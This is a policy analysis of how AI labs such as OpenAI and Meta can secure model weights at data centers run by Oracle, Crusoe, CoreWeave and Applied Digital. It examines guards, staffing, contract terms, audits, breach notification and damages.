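The site has been difficult to protect, whoever the guards work for. Oracle (2025) said in a September fact sheet that more than 6,400 construction workers came to the campus every day. By then OpenAI was already running workloads in one building. Builders were still fitting out four others in July 2026, so for most of a year the guards had to keep changing groups of construction workers away from running servers. An intruder with a hard hat and a borrowed badge is harder to notice on a building site than at a finished data center.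 Construction next door will continue into 2027, though those workers may use a separate entrance.

OpenAI has advertised for at least two kinds of technician to work in Abilene five days a week. One listing, *Datacenter Networking Technician, AI Compute Deployment*, is for a technician who would inspect network equipment on the data center floor, test the fiber-optic cables and help install them when needed. The technician would also help set the criteria for accepting finished work. That could give OpenAI some influence over a network that another company builds, especially if Oracle can't hand over a hall until it meets those criteria.

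The hardware technician would do less hands-on work. According to OpenAI's *Datacenter Hardware Operations Technician, AI Compute Infrastructure*, the technician would be the main on-site contact for hardware, plan repairs with Oracle and its vendors, and check that their work met OpenAI's needs. OpenAI says the technician would not direct partner staff and that the job requires "respecting their operational ownership". If an Oracle technician opened the wrong server, OpenAI's employee could object and report it but could not order them to stop.

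The advertisements show that Oracle was willing to have OpenAI employees in the building, or at least that OpenAI expected it to be, but they don't show whether OpenAI filled the jobs. The duties concern reliability and repairs, so they are weak evidence that OpenAI wanted the technicians there for security. Still, a technician who visits the racks every day may notice a door left open or a device that doesn't belong.

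OpenAI is also hiring people for physical security across its data centers. Aplyr's *Data Center Physical Security Regional Lead*, a copy of an OpenAI advertisement, describes a manager who would oversee barriers, cameras, secure doors and access control, and travel about a quarter of the time, partly for audits and risk assessments. OpenAI has also advertised for an engineer to define its standards for access control, video surveillance and intrusion detection. OpenAI can apply those standards directly at a site it designs itself, but it would have to persuade Oracle to adopt them at Abilene.

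### How a request reaches the guards

Suppose OpenAI wants a second person present whenever someone opens a server that holds model weights at Abilene. OpenAI would ask Oracle, which owns the servers. Oracle could instruct its own employees immediately, but it might have to amend its contracts with outside companies that service the machines.

OpenAI would find it harder to have every vehicle searched as it leaves the campus. If Crusoe controls the gate, Oracle would have to ask Crusoe, using whatever rights it has under the lease. Crusoe might need agreement from Lancium, or from Microsoft if Microsoft's contractors use the same road. Any of these companies could refuse, ask for money or take months to answer. If Crusoe refused, OpenAI could not normally enforce Oracle's lease, because a company that hasn't signed a contract usually has no right to sue under it. OpenAI would have a claim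 against Oracle only if Oracle had promised the searches.

Reports of a problem may have to pass through the same companies in reverse order. A guard who finds a stranger in a loading area might tell Crusoe, whose managers tell Oracle, whose managers tell OpenAI. An OpenAI technician on site could hear about it directly from the guard, but probably only during working hours.

OpenAI might avoid some of this if it has its own contract with Crusoe, but it is unclear whether it does. WTOP News describes Crusoe as building the campus "for OpenAI and Oracle", which doesn't show who signed contracts with whom. The advertisement for a hardware technician suggests an indirect relationship, because the technician would coordinate with Oracle and its vendors, and Crusoe is never mentioned. A short agreement between all three companies about guards and access would give OpenAI direct rights without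 changing the lease, but there is no public sign of one.

Even without a contract, OpenAI may have some influence over Crusoe, because OpenAI uses all eight buildings and is developing more than half a dozen other sites that Crusoe might want to build. But Crusoe had a replacement for OpenAI on the expansion within weeks. The Decoder's *Microsoft snaps up Texas data center that Oracle and OpenAI left behind*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Microsoft agreed to lease about 700 megawatts there. With other customers ready to take its buildings, Crusoe has less reason to accept expensive security requests from a company that doesn't pay it rent.

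### Who may work on CoreWeave's machines

Under the agreement that CoreWeave filed, CoreWeave must provide all the personnel for OpenAI's clusters, including the "smart hands" at the racks, and make sure they have enough experience and skill. The main text has no rule on background checks or on how long a technician must have worked for CoreWeave before touching OpenAI's machines, although Exhibit E may have both.

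OpenAI's clearest power over who does the work is its right to approve subcontractors for any "Core Aspect of the Services". That would surely cover an outside company hired to repair OpenAI's servers, but not a groundskeeping contractor, even if its workers had gate passes.

OpenAI approves subcontractors by company rather than by individual worker. If it approves a repair company with 200 employees, the contract's main text gives it no say over which of them come to the site, or over anyone the company hires later. OpenAI had already approved some subcontractors when it signed, but CoreWeave redacted their names.

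The exemption for CoreWeave's own affiliates lets it make routine arrangements with its loan subsidiaries without seeking approval. But an affiliate is any company in which CoreWeave holds more than half the voting rights. CoreWeave could therefore buy a repair company and immediately send its technicians to OpenAI's racks without approval, unless an order form or exhibit prohibits it.

There is another small gap in CoreWeave's promise that its "Subcontractors" will comply with the Security Standards. The agreement defines that capitalized term by reference to the companies OpenAI had approved at signing, so the promise may not cover affiliates or companies that OpenAI approved later. This probably matters little in practice, because CoreWeave is liable for all its subcontractors' actions.

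A landlord might also count as a subcontractor. The agreement's definition of a security incident includes unauthorized access to a "subcontractor's facilities" associated with OpenAI's confidential information, so the drafters evidently expected some subcontractors to have facilities. If landlords count and their work is a core aspect of the service, OpenAI could refuse to let CoreWeave put its machines in a particular landlord's data center. CoreWeave could argue that a landlord only leases space and performs no part of the service. The redacted list of approved companies might show whether landlords count.

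Even if landlords don't count, CoreWeave can't ignore what they do, because the Security Standards also cover physical security. Its leases therefore need to be at least as strict as its promises to customers.

### What CoreWeave's landlord controls

One such lease is partly public. Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2025) contains CoreWeave's lease of 28 August 2025 for a building with six 25-megawatt data halls on a campus in Ellendale, North Dakota. The published text doesn't show which of CoreWeave's customers will use the building, so the lease is an example of how CoreWeave rents space, not evidence about OpenAI's machines.

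Applied Digital provides the guards. Its duties include "24x7x365 physical onsite security", keycard access to the building and the halls, and video cameras. CoreWeave's staff may enter their halls at any hour, subject to those controls. CoreWeave repairs the servers, but Applied Digital decides who has keycard access, unless a schedule to the lease gives CoreWeave control of the access list. Applied Digital's cameras may also record which racks CoreWeave's technicians work on and when.

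The detailed security requirements are in Schedule N, which Applied Digital left out of the filing. Schedule N binds the landlord roughly as Exhibit E binds CoreWeave, and a lab would want to know whether the two match. If Exhibit E required CoreWeave to keep camera footage for a year and Schedule N required Applied Digital to keep it for only 30 days, CoreWeave would have to install its own cameras or breach Exhibit E. The lease came more than three months after OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, so CoreWeave had time to copy any stricter terms into it.

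Applied Digital also writes the site rules. It may change them at its "sole but good faith discretion" for safety, care, cleanliness or good order, as long as the changes don't cost CoreWeave money or interfere with its use of the halls. The landlord can't use this power to override Schedule N, because the lease and its schedules prevail over the site rules, but it could introduce a new visitor procedure without asking CoreWeave or its customers. CoreWeave must make its staff, contractors and guests follow the rules, but breaking them generally isn't a default under the lease.

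The guards work for the landlord, Applied Digital, which also maintains the power and cooling systems that serve the halls. It provides liquid cooling, so some of this work may bring its engineers or contractors close to the servers. It also controls the common areas, including the loading areas through which new servers might arrive. This lease and Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2026) suggest that CoreWeave leases all three of the campus's data centers, which reduces the danger from other tenants but not from the landlord's own staff.

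Network staff also have to enter the building. CoreWeave's connections to outside telecommunications carriers run through two "meet-me rooms". CoreWeave must order those connections through its landlord, Applied Digital, which must also let in carriers that CoreWeave chooses. Someone who tampered with a cable in either room could intercept traffic entering or leaving the site, so a lab should encrypt everything that leaves the cluster.

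The lease may allow a lab's own employees on site. Its site rules apply to CoreWeave's "invitees" and representatives as well as its staff, so CoreWeave can evidently bring guests. CoreWeave and its guests may also get early access to inspect a hall before its lease begins, under conditions that are partly redacted. A lab's security team could use such a visit to check doors, cameras and cable routes before servers arrive, when changes are cheapest.

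A permanent team could be harder to arrange. The lease treats an agreement that lets a third party use any part of CoreWeave's space as a "Transfer", with an exception for CoreWeave's employees, agents and "occasional guests". An OpenAI engineer who visited twice a year would be an occasional guest, but ten OpenAI technicians with their own desks and lockers might not be, and CoreWeave might then need Applied Digital's consent. Such a team may count as a permitted transfer, but Applied Digital redacted the definition of that term.

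If a lab asks for something that Schedule N doesn't require, such as searching everyone who leaves the building, CoreWeave has few ways to make its landlord agree. It can offer money or point out that it is probably the campus's only data center tenant. It can end the lease early, but only by paying all the base rent for the remaining term. If the site rules allow, it could instead post its own guards at the doors of its halls and leave the front entrance as it is.

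CoreWeave has some say over who its landlord is. The lease sets conditions for an "Acceptable Counterparty" to take over the property or the lease, and one condition excludes CoreWeave's competitors. These include every company CoreWeave names as a competitor in its securities filings, plus a limited number of others it can add by written notice. A lab worried about a rival buying the building could ask CoreWeave to add that rival to the list. This form of flow-down would not require a change to the lease.

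### Ways to staff a site

A lab could ask for any of four arrangements, some of which it could combine.

| Arrangement | What the lab gains | What it still can't control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's staff, vetted by the lab | A chance to reject companies or people it distrusts | What approved people do at the rack | OpenAI approves some of CoreWeave's subcontractors; a right to vet individual technicians is only plausible |
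| Escorted access | A witness to each repair | Guards, gates and anyone who gets in without an escort | Plausible, but no published contract requires it |
| Lab staff alongside the provider's | Daily knowledge of the site | The provider's staff | OpenAI has advertised such jobs at Abilene |
| Site run by the lab | Power to choose staff, guards and procedures | Outside contractors' employees, except through their contracts | OpenAI has advertised for facility managers without naming a site |

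Vetting individual technicians would suit a provider that already keeps a separate crew for the lab. OpenAI could adapt the rules it sets for professional services companies. CoreWeave would have to decide what to do with any technician OpenAI rejected. It could move the person to another customer's machines, but that customer might object. Under the May 2025 agreement, CoreWeave covers claims that outsiders bring against OpenAI over CoreWeave's hiring practices, but it might refuse to cover a claim over a rejection OpenAI insisted on.

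Escorts would cost little compared with the machines. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, since each works 40 of the week's 168 hours and needs time for leave and training. Epoch AI cites a regulatory filing that describes four data halls in one of the Abilene buildings. If all eight buildings have the same layout, keeping one escort in every hall would take 160 people. At $200,000 a year each, which is within the range OpenAI advertised for its hardware technician, they would cost $160 million over five years. That is about half a percent of the $31.2 billion that Epoch estimates the campus cost.

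But 160 escorts would also be 160 more people for an attacker to bribe, and most of them would have nothing to do most of the time. A lab would do better to escort only technicians who open servers holding weights, and to schedule those repairs for a few fixed times each day. Broken servers would then wait longer for repair, and a provider that guarantees the lab a certain level of uptime would reasonably ask that the delay not count against it.

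Putting lab staff beside the provider's, as OpenAI planned at Abilene, requires the fewest changes to how the provider works but gives the lab the least power. Lab employees who need Oracle's goodwill to do their jobs may hesitate to report its technicians for small lapses, and an employee who works five days a week isn't there for the night shift. For the arrangement to be useful for security, a lab would need a written right for its staff to enter any hall without notice and to halt a repair while the two companies discuss it. Neither right appears in OpenAI's job advertisements for Abilene.

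A lab that runs the whole site no longer has to ask for these rights. OpenAI's *Facilities Operations Manager* describes a job leading the day-to-day operation of power, cooling and control systems at its computing campuses. OpenAI's *Site Operations Technician* describes a team that inspects sites, audits racks and helps coordinate access. The technician's duties would fit a partner's campus as well as OpenAI's own, but the manager's job suggests OpenAI means to operate some buildings itself. It would still rely on outside companies, since the manager would supervise vendors and contractors. But OpenAI would sign the contracts with them, so it could include its own rules on background checks and access without going through Oracle or a neocloud.

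## How can a lab check the promises, and what can it do if they are broken?

OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave allows OpenAI to attack CoreWeave's systems to look for weaknesses, but the main text gives it no general right to inspect a site. If CoreWeave neglected its duties and someone stole a model, OpenAI could argue for unlimited damages. Meta's damages would be capped, and it could not recover lost profits. CoreWeave probably worries more about losing future orders than about either claim, because a theft is hard to trace and the victim would have to prove that CoreWeave was at fault.

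### Testing CoreWeave's systems

Section 4(b) of the agreement that CoreWeave filed covers attempts by OpenAI to scan CoreWeave's systems, bypass their login checks or do security research on them. It doesn't explicitly permit these tests, but it sets conditions for them and then calls them a "right". The main text doesn't require OpenAI to give notice. A surprise test is more informative because it shows how CoreWeave's staff normally respond.

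OpenAI must promptly hand over the test results and take reasonable care not to cause a security incident. If a test interrupts the service, the lost hours don't count as downtime, so OpenAI presumably gets no compensation for them.

It is less clear how deeply OpenAI may test. A tester usually has to reverse engineer a server's firmware to look for hidden flaws, and section 3(c) forbids OpenAI to reverse engineer CoreWeave's systems. OpenAI could reply that section 4(b) expressly mentions security research. Exhibit B, the acceptable use policy, might settle the matter because exhibits prevail over the main text, but CoreWeave didn't publish it.

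Testing the building's physical security is harder still. The agreement defines CoreWeave's systems to include infrastructure that its subcontractors use, so a door lock might count, and OpenAI might claim the right to send in a tester with a borrowed badge. But a landlord who never signed OpenAI's agreement could have the tester arrested. CoreWeave would therefore have to get the landlord's permission for any realistic test of the guards.

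Even a good test leaves a lot unchecked. It can show that an administrator's password was easy to guess, but not whether CoreWeave vetted the administrator or erased the drives that failed last month. OpenAI needs records or a site visit to check those things.

### Records and visits

CoreWeave must, on reasonable request, give OpenAI information about the security standards it "employs". A copy of the rule on visitor badges would clearly qualify, but last month's list of visitors might not, because it shows whether CoreWeave followed the rule rather than what the rule is.

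OpenAI may have a right to inspect sites under one of the unpublished exhibits. The security exhibit and the data processing agreement are the obvious places for one. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation requires contracts for processing personal data to allow audits, including inspections. Such an audit would concern users' personal data, not model weights, but the auditor would look at many of the same doors, passwords and logs as one checking the security of the weights.

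### What an outside audit adds

Most customers have to rely on auditors whom CoreWeave hires. CoreWeave's post on its architecture says its bare metal and Kubernetes services have SOC 2 Type II certification. Its trust page also lists three ISO standards: 27001, 27017 for cloud services and 27018 for personal data in public clouds. Customers can ask for the audit reports if they sign a confidentiality agreement, according to CoreWeave's *Trust Center*. CoreWeave's *Compliance programs* says they can also request policies and descriptions of individual controls.

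A SOC 2 Type 1 audit, the simpler kind, covers the design of security controls on one day. A Type 2 audit also checks whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, has published a Type 1 report. Its *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) covers one named computing platform on 1 August 2025. Suppose a company has a rule that it cancels a technician's badge within a day of the technician leaving. A Type 1 auditor checks that the rule exists and makes sense, while a Type 2 auditor also picks some technicians who left and looks up when their badges stopped working.

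An auditor can examine staff records and administrator accounts that CoreWeave would never show a customer. One audit also serves every customer, so CoreWeave doesn't have to admit a separate inspection team for each.

The audited company, however, describes its own system and normally chooses the controls that the auditor tests. A lab therefore has to read the audit report to see whether it covers the management plane and the particular site. The lab may also need the landlord's report, because CoreWeave often doesn't run the building.

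CoreWeave also pays outside firms to attack its systems. Board Cybersecurity's *CoreWeave, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2026), which reproduces a passage from the company's annual report, mentions regular penetration tests and a team that monitors insider threats. A lab could ask for the results of those tests, though the published agreement doesn't clearly entitle OpenAI to them.

### Who has to report a break-in

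OpenAI must tell CoreWeave within 72 hours of learning of an incident that affects CoreWeave's service, systems or confidential information. CoreWeave must tell OpenAI "without undue delay", followed by a redaction where a deadline would fit. The Meta agreement that CoreWeave filed is worded more strictly. It requires notice "immediately" and within a redacted time limit, or sooner if data protection law sets a shorter deadline.

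CoreWeave's deadline for notifying customers starts only when it becomes aware of an incident. CoreWeave says its contracts require outside providers to report incidents, but those providers may be slow. If a landlord's guard finds a forced door on Friday night and the landlord calls CoreWeave on Monday, OpenAI may hear nothing all weekend. A thief could copy a one-terabyte file in about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection. Notification therefore rarely stops a theft, but once notified, the lab can change its passwords, look for other stolen files and warn the authorities.

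Some break-ins may not require notice. OpenAI's agreement defines a security incident as one in which an unauthorized person gets at the other company's confidential information, or enters a subcontractor's facility associated with OpenAI's confidential information. If an intruder spent a week in CoreWeave's management plane without reaching any of that information, CoreWeave could argue that no incident had occurred. The definition also doesn't count unauthorized entry alone as an incident when CoreWeave runs the facility itself. Exhibit E may fill both gaps.

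### Who holds the evidence

Each company leads the investigation on its own side, so CoreWeave would investigate whether it had left its own systems vulnerable. It keeps outside forensic firms on call, according to its annual report, but it chooses and pays them.

The agreement requires CoreWeave to preserve all related records and other evidence, cooperate fully with OpenAI's investigation, consult OpenAI on a plan to prevent a repeat, and recommend steps for OpenAI to take. OpenAI's investigators have no express right to copy CoreWeave's logs or examine its servers, though they could argue that full cooperation includes both. Meta's published text has no rule on preserving evidence.

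In court, OpenAI would have to show that CoreWeave broke a standard and that the breach caused the loss. A notice from CoreWeave doesn't count as an admission of fault unless CoreWeave admits fault in it. OpenAI would want its own copy of the logs as early as possible, since many systems automatically overwrite old records.

### What OpenAI and Meta could claim

Suppose an intruder gets into a CoreWeave management server through a flaw that the security standards required CoreWeave to patch, and copies the weights of an unreleased model. OpenAI's agreement has a general ceiling on damages and a separate one for breaches of the security standards, but CoreWeave redacted both amounts. The separate ceiling is probably higher, since that is the usual reason for having one, but this can't be confirmed from the published text. Each ceiling covers total liability across all incidents, so one large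 claim could use up most of the money available for the next.

The agreement also bars claims for "lost revenues" and indirect losses, with some exceptions. If weights are stolen, this exclusion could matter more than the ceiling, because the worst harm is likely to be business the lab loses to whoever has the copy.

Neither the ceilings nor the bar applies if CoreWeave breached its confidentiality obligations, so OpenAI would try to present the theft as a breach of confidentiality as well as security.

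OpenAI could reasonably argue that an unpatched server might breach Section 6, which requires CoreWeave to protect confidential information from outsiders with at least the care it takes over its own most important secrets. Another clause mentions damages from the disclosure of OpenAI's files "caused by CoreWeave's breach of Section 6", so the lawyers evidently expected the confidentiality rules to cover those files.

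CoreWeave would answer that the companies specifically agreed on a separate ceiling for security failures, that a court should respect it, and that it would be almost pointless if it covered no leaks. OpenAI could reply that the ceiling would still cover failures that destroy files or interrupt the service without revealing anything. Both readings fit the published text, and Exhibit E or a redacted passage could show which is right. OpenAI's case would be stronger if a CoreWeave employee had copied the weights, because CoreWeave also promises not to access OpenAI's files.

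Meta can't use this argument. Its agreement states that a breach of the privacy or security sections "shall not constitute a breach" of the confidentiality section. If its weights were stolen, Meta would be left with a security claim, and the ceiling on that claim is redacted. The agreement's ban on claims for lost profits appears to apply even to true confidentiality breaches, because the published exception lifts only the ceiling. A redacted sentence in the same section could change this.

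| Basis of the claim | OpenAI, May 2025 | Meta, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the security terms | Separate ceiling; no lost revenue | Separate ceiling; no lost profits or revenue |
| Breach of confidentiality | No ceiling; lost revenue allowed | No ceiling, but no lost profits or revenue; security breaches don't qualify |
| Gross negligence or wilful misconduct | No ceiling; lost revenue allowed | No visible exception |
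| Outsiders' claims over a security incident | CoreWeave pays for its share of the fault, up to the separate ceiling | No visible cover |

Hypothetical figures show how much the payout depends on the reading. Suppose the theft costs the lab $50 million in investigation and repairs and $1 billion in lost revenue, and the ceiling for security breaches is $200 million. On CoreWeave's reading, OpenAI would get $50 million, because the bar on lost revenue excludes the $1 billion before the ceiling applies. On OpenAI's reading, it would get the full $1.05 billion if it could prove the loss. Meta would get $50 million for the same losses.

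OpenAI can also get past the limits if CoreWeave or a subcontractor is grossly negligent, meaning extremely careless. A single missed patch probably wouldn't qualify, but ignoring repeated warnings about the same flaw might. OpenAI's own test results could therefore become important evidence if CoreWeave received them and did nothing.

CoreWeave covers third parties' claims over a security incident only if it broke the standards. But it also covers claims that allege its negligence, which might help OpenAI where no written standard applied. If both companies were at fault, they split the liability.

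Meta's remedy is also narrow if CoreWeave breaks its promise not to materially reduce security. Meta may only end the agreement and get back fees it has paid in advance for the remaining term. If CoreWeave removed half the cameras from a hall and nothing went missing, Meta would have to choose between putting up with it and giving up its machines. (It could still bring a separate claim if the cameras were also a requirement of its security exhibit.)

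### Leaving the contract

OpenAI can end its agreement if CoreWeave commits a material breach and doesn't cure it within a redacted number of days. CoreWeave gets more time if it has started the work, is using its best efforts and can finish by a later deadline. It could install a missing patch in an afternoon, but no repair can undo the theft of model weights, and the companies could disagree about whether fixing the vulnerability cures the breach of contract.

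OpenAI and CoreWeave could also disagree about whether a breach of the security standards is material. Any breach of the publicity clause automatically counts as material, so CoreWeave would commit a material breach by using OpenAI's logo in an advertisement without approval. The contract's main text has no such rule for the security standards.

After termination, CoreWeave keeps the service running for a transition period. OpenAI can shorten the period's minimum length, and the maximum is redacted. OpenAI must pay for the service during this period and can't avoid the fees by declining it. The transition period gives OpenAI time to move its work elsewhere, but it might spend that time paying for machines it no longer trusts. Meta's published text has no transition period.

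Withholding payment would put pressure on CoreWeave more quickly, but both agreements forbid the customer to hold back fees to offset what CoreWeave owes it. OpenAI could dispute an invoice in good faith, and CoreWeave may not suspend the service over a disputed bill. But OpenAI would need a reason why it didn't owe the fee, such as a server that didn't match the order form.

A lab that ends a contract over a broken promise may need to recover money it has already paid. CoreWeave's customers have typically paid 15% to 25% of a contract's value in advance, according to its annual report. On OpenAI's September 2025 order, that would be roughly $1 billion to $1.6 billion, though the order's terms are confidential. Meta's agreement entitles it to a refund of unused prepayments if it terminates because CoreWeave breached the contract. The published text of OpenAI's agreement provides for such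 a refund only after a long interruption from an event such as a natural disaster, but the text after the termination clause is redacted and may cover refunds after a breach.

A lab that left in late 2026 would also have had trouble finding other machines. CoreWeave raised its prices by 25% in July and by another 10% later in the quarter, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). If OpenAI had to pay the combined 37.5% more to replace the September order, it would spend about $8 million extra a week. OpenAI could try to recover the difference as damages, but Meta's agreement expressly excludes the cost of "cover", the legal term for buying a substitute.

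Losing a customer in November might not have hurt CoreWeave much. Its chief executive told analysts that month that it could sell all its capacity to waiting buyers, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). It might even have rented the same servers out for more, though a new customer would still have had to satisfy the lenders who financed the machines.

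### Does any of this deter carelessness?

A lab might be unable to collect a very large award, because CoreWeave has debts and its lenders have claims on the machines. CoreWeave has cyber insurance but warns investors that the policy may not cover every loss. A court judgment large enough to compensate for the theft of a frontier model could push the company towards bankruptcy while the lab's other work is still running on its servers.

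Losing customers' trust is probably a stronger deterrent. In its annual report, CoreWeave warns that it could lose customers and sales over even an alleged breach. The ceilings in its contracts don't limit that loss. One badly handled theft could alarm all its large customers at once. OpenAI can punish CoreWeave before 2031 by placing its next order elsewhere.

Reputation works only if people hear about the failure, though, and the victim may prefer to keep quiet. CoreWeave also said in March 2026 that no cybersecurity incident had materially affected its business, but that statement is about harm to CoreWeave, not to its customers. A theft could be a disaster for one lab and barely show in CoreWeave's accounts, particularly if nobody had noticed it yet.

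CoreWeave has made public two problems that give some idea of how customers respond, but both involved delivery, not security. CoreWeave once lacked enough power for a customer's project and had to issue service credits to that customer. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025, after an outside developer fell behind on a data center, the customer accepted a later schedule and extended its contract, so CoreWeave kept the contract's full value. The customer could see that the machines were late, and it still needed them. A dispute about guards or firmware would be much easier to keep private, because the contracts are confidential.

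Damages after a theft are a weak incentive. If CoreWeave neglects a control that its contract requires, it might save $5 million a year (*C*) and raise the yearly chance of a theft from 1% to 2%, an added risk (*r*) of one percentage point. If the lab has an even chance (*d*) of discovering the theft and proving the cause, the threat of a lawsuit outweighs the saving only when damages exceed *C* / (*r* × *d*), which is $1 billion in this example. If the theft would cost the lab $2 billion, the neglect saves CoreWeave $5 million a year but costs the lab an average of $20 million a year.

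A penalty for the neglect itself could be far smaller. If inspectors had an 80% chance of catching it each year, a payment of just over $6.25 million would remove the saving. The lab wouldn't have to wait for a theft or prove how much it had lost. Cloud companies already give customers credits for downtime without requiring proof of harm. A lab could ask for similar credits whenever a camera was off or an unlisted technician entered its hall. Without access to the logs or a right to inspect the site, though, it would depend on CoreWeave to report its own violations.
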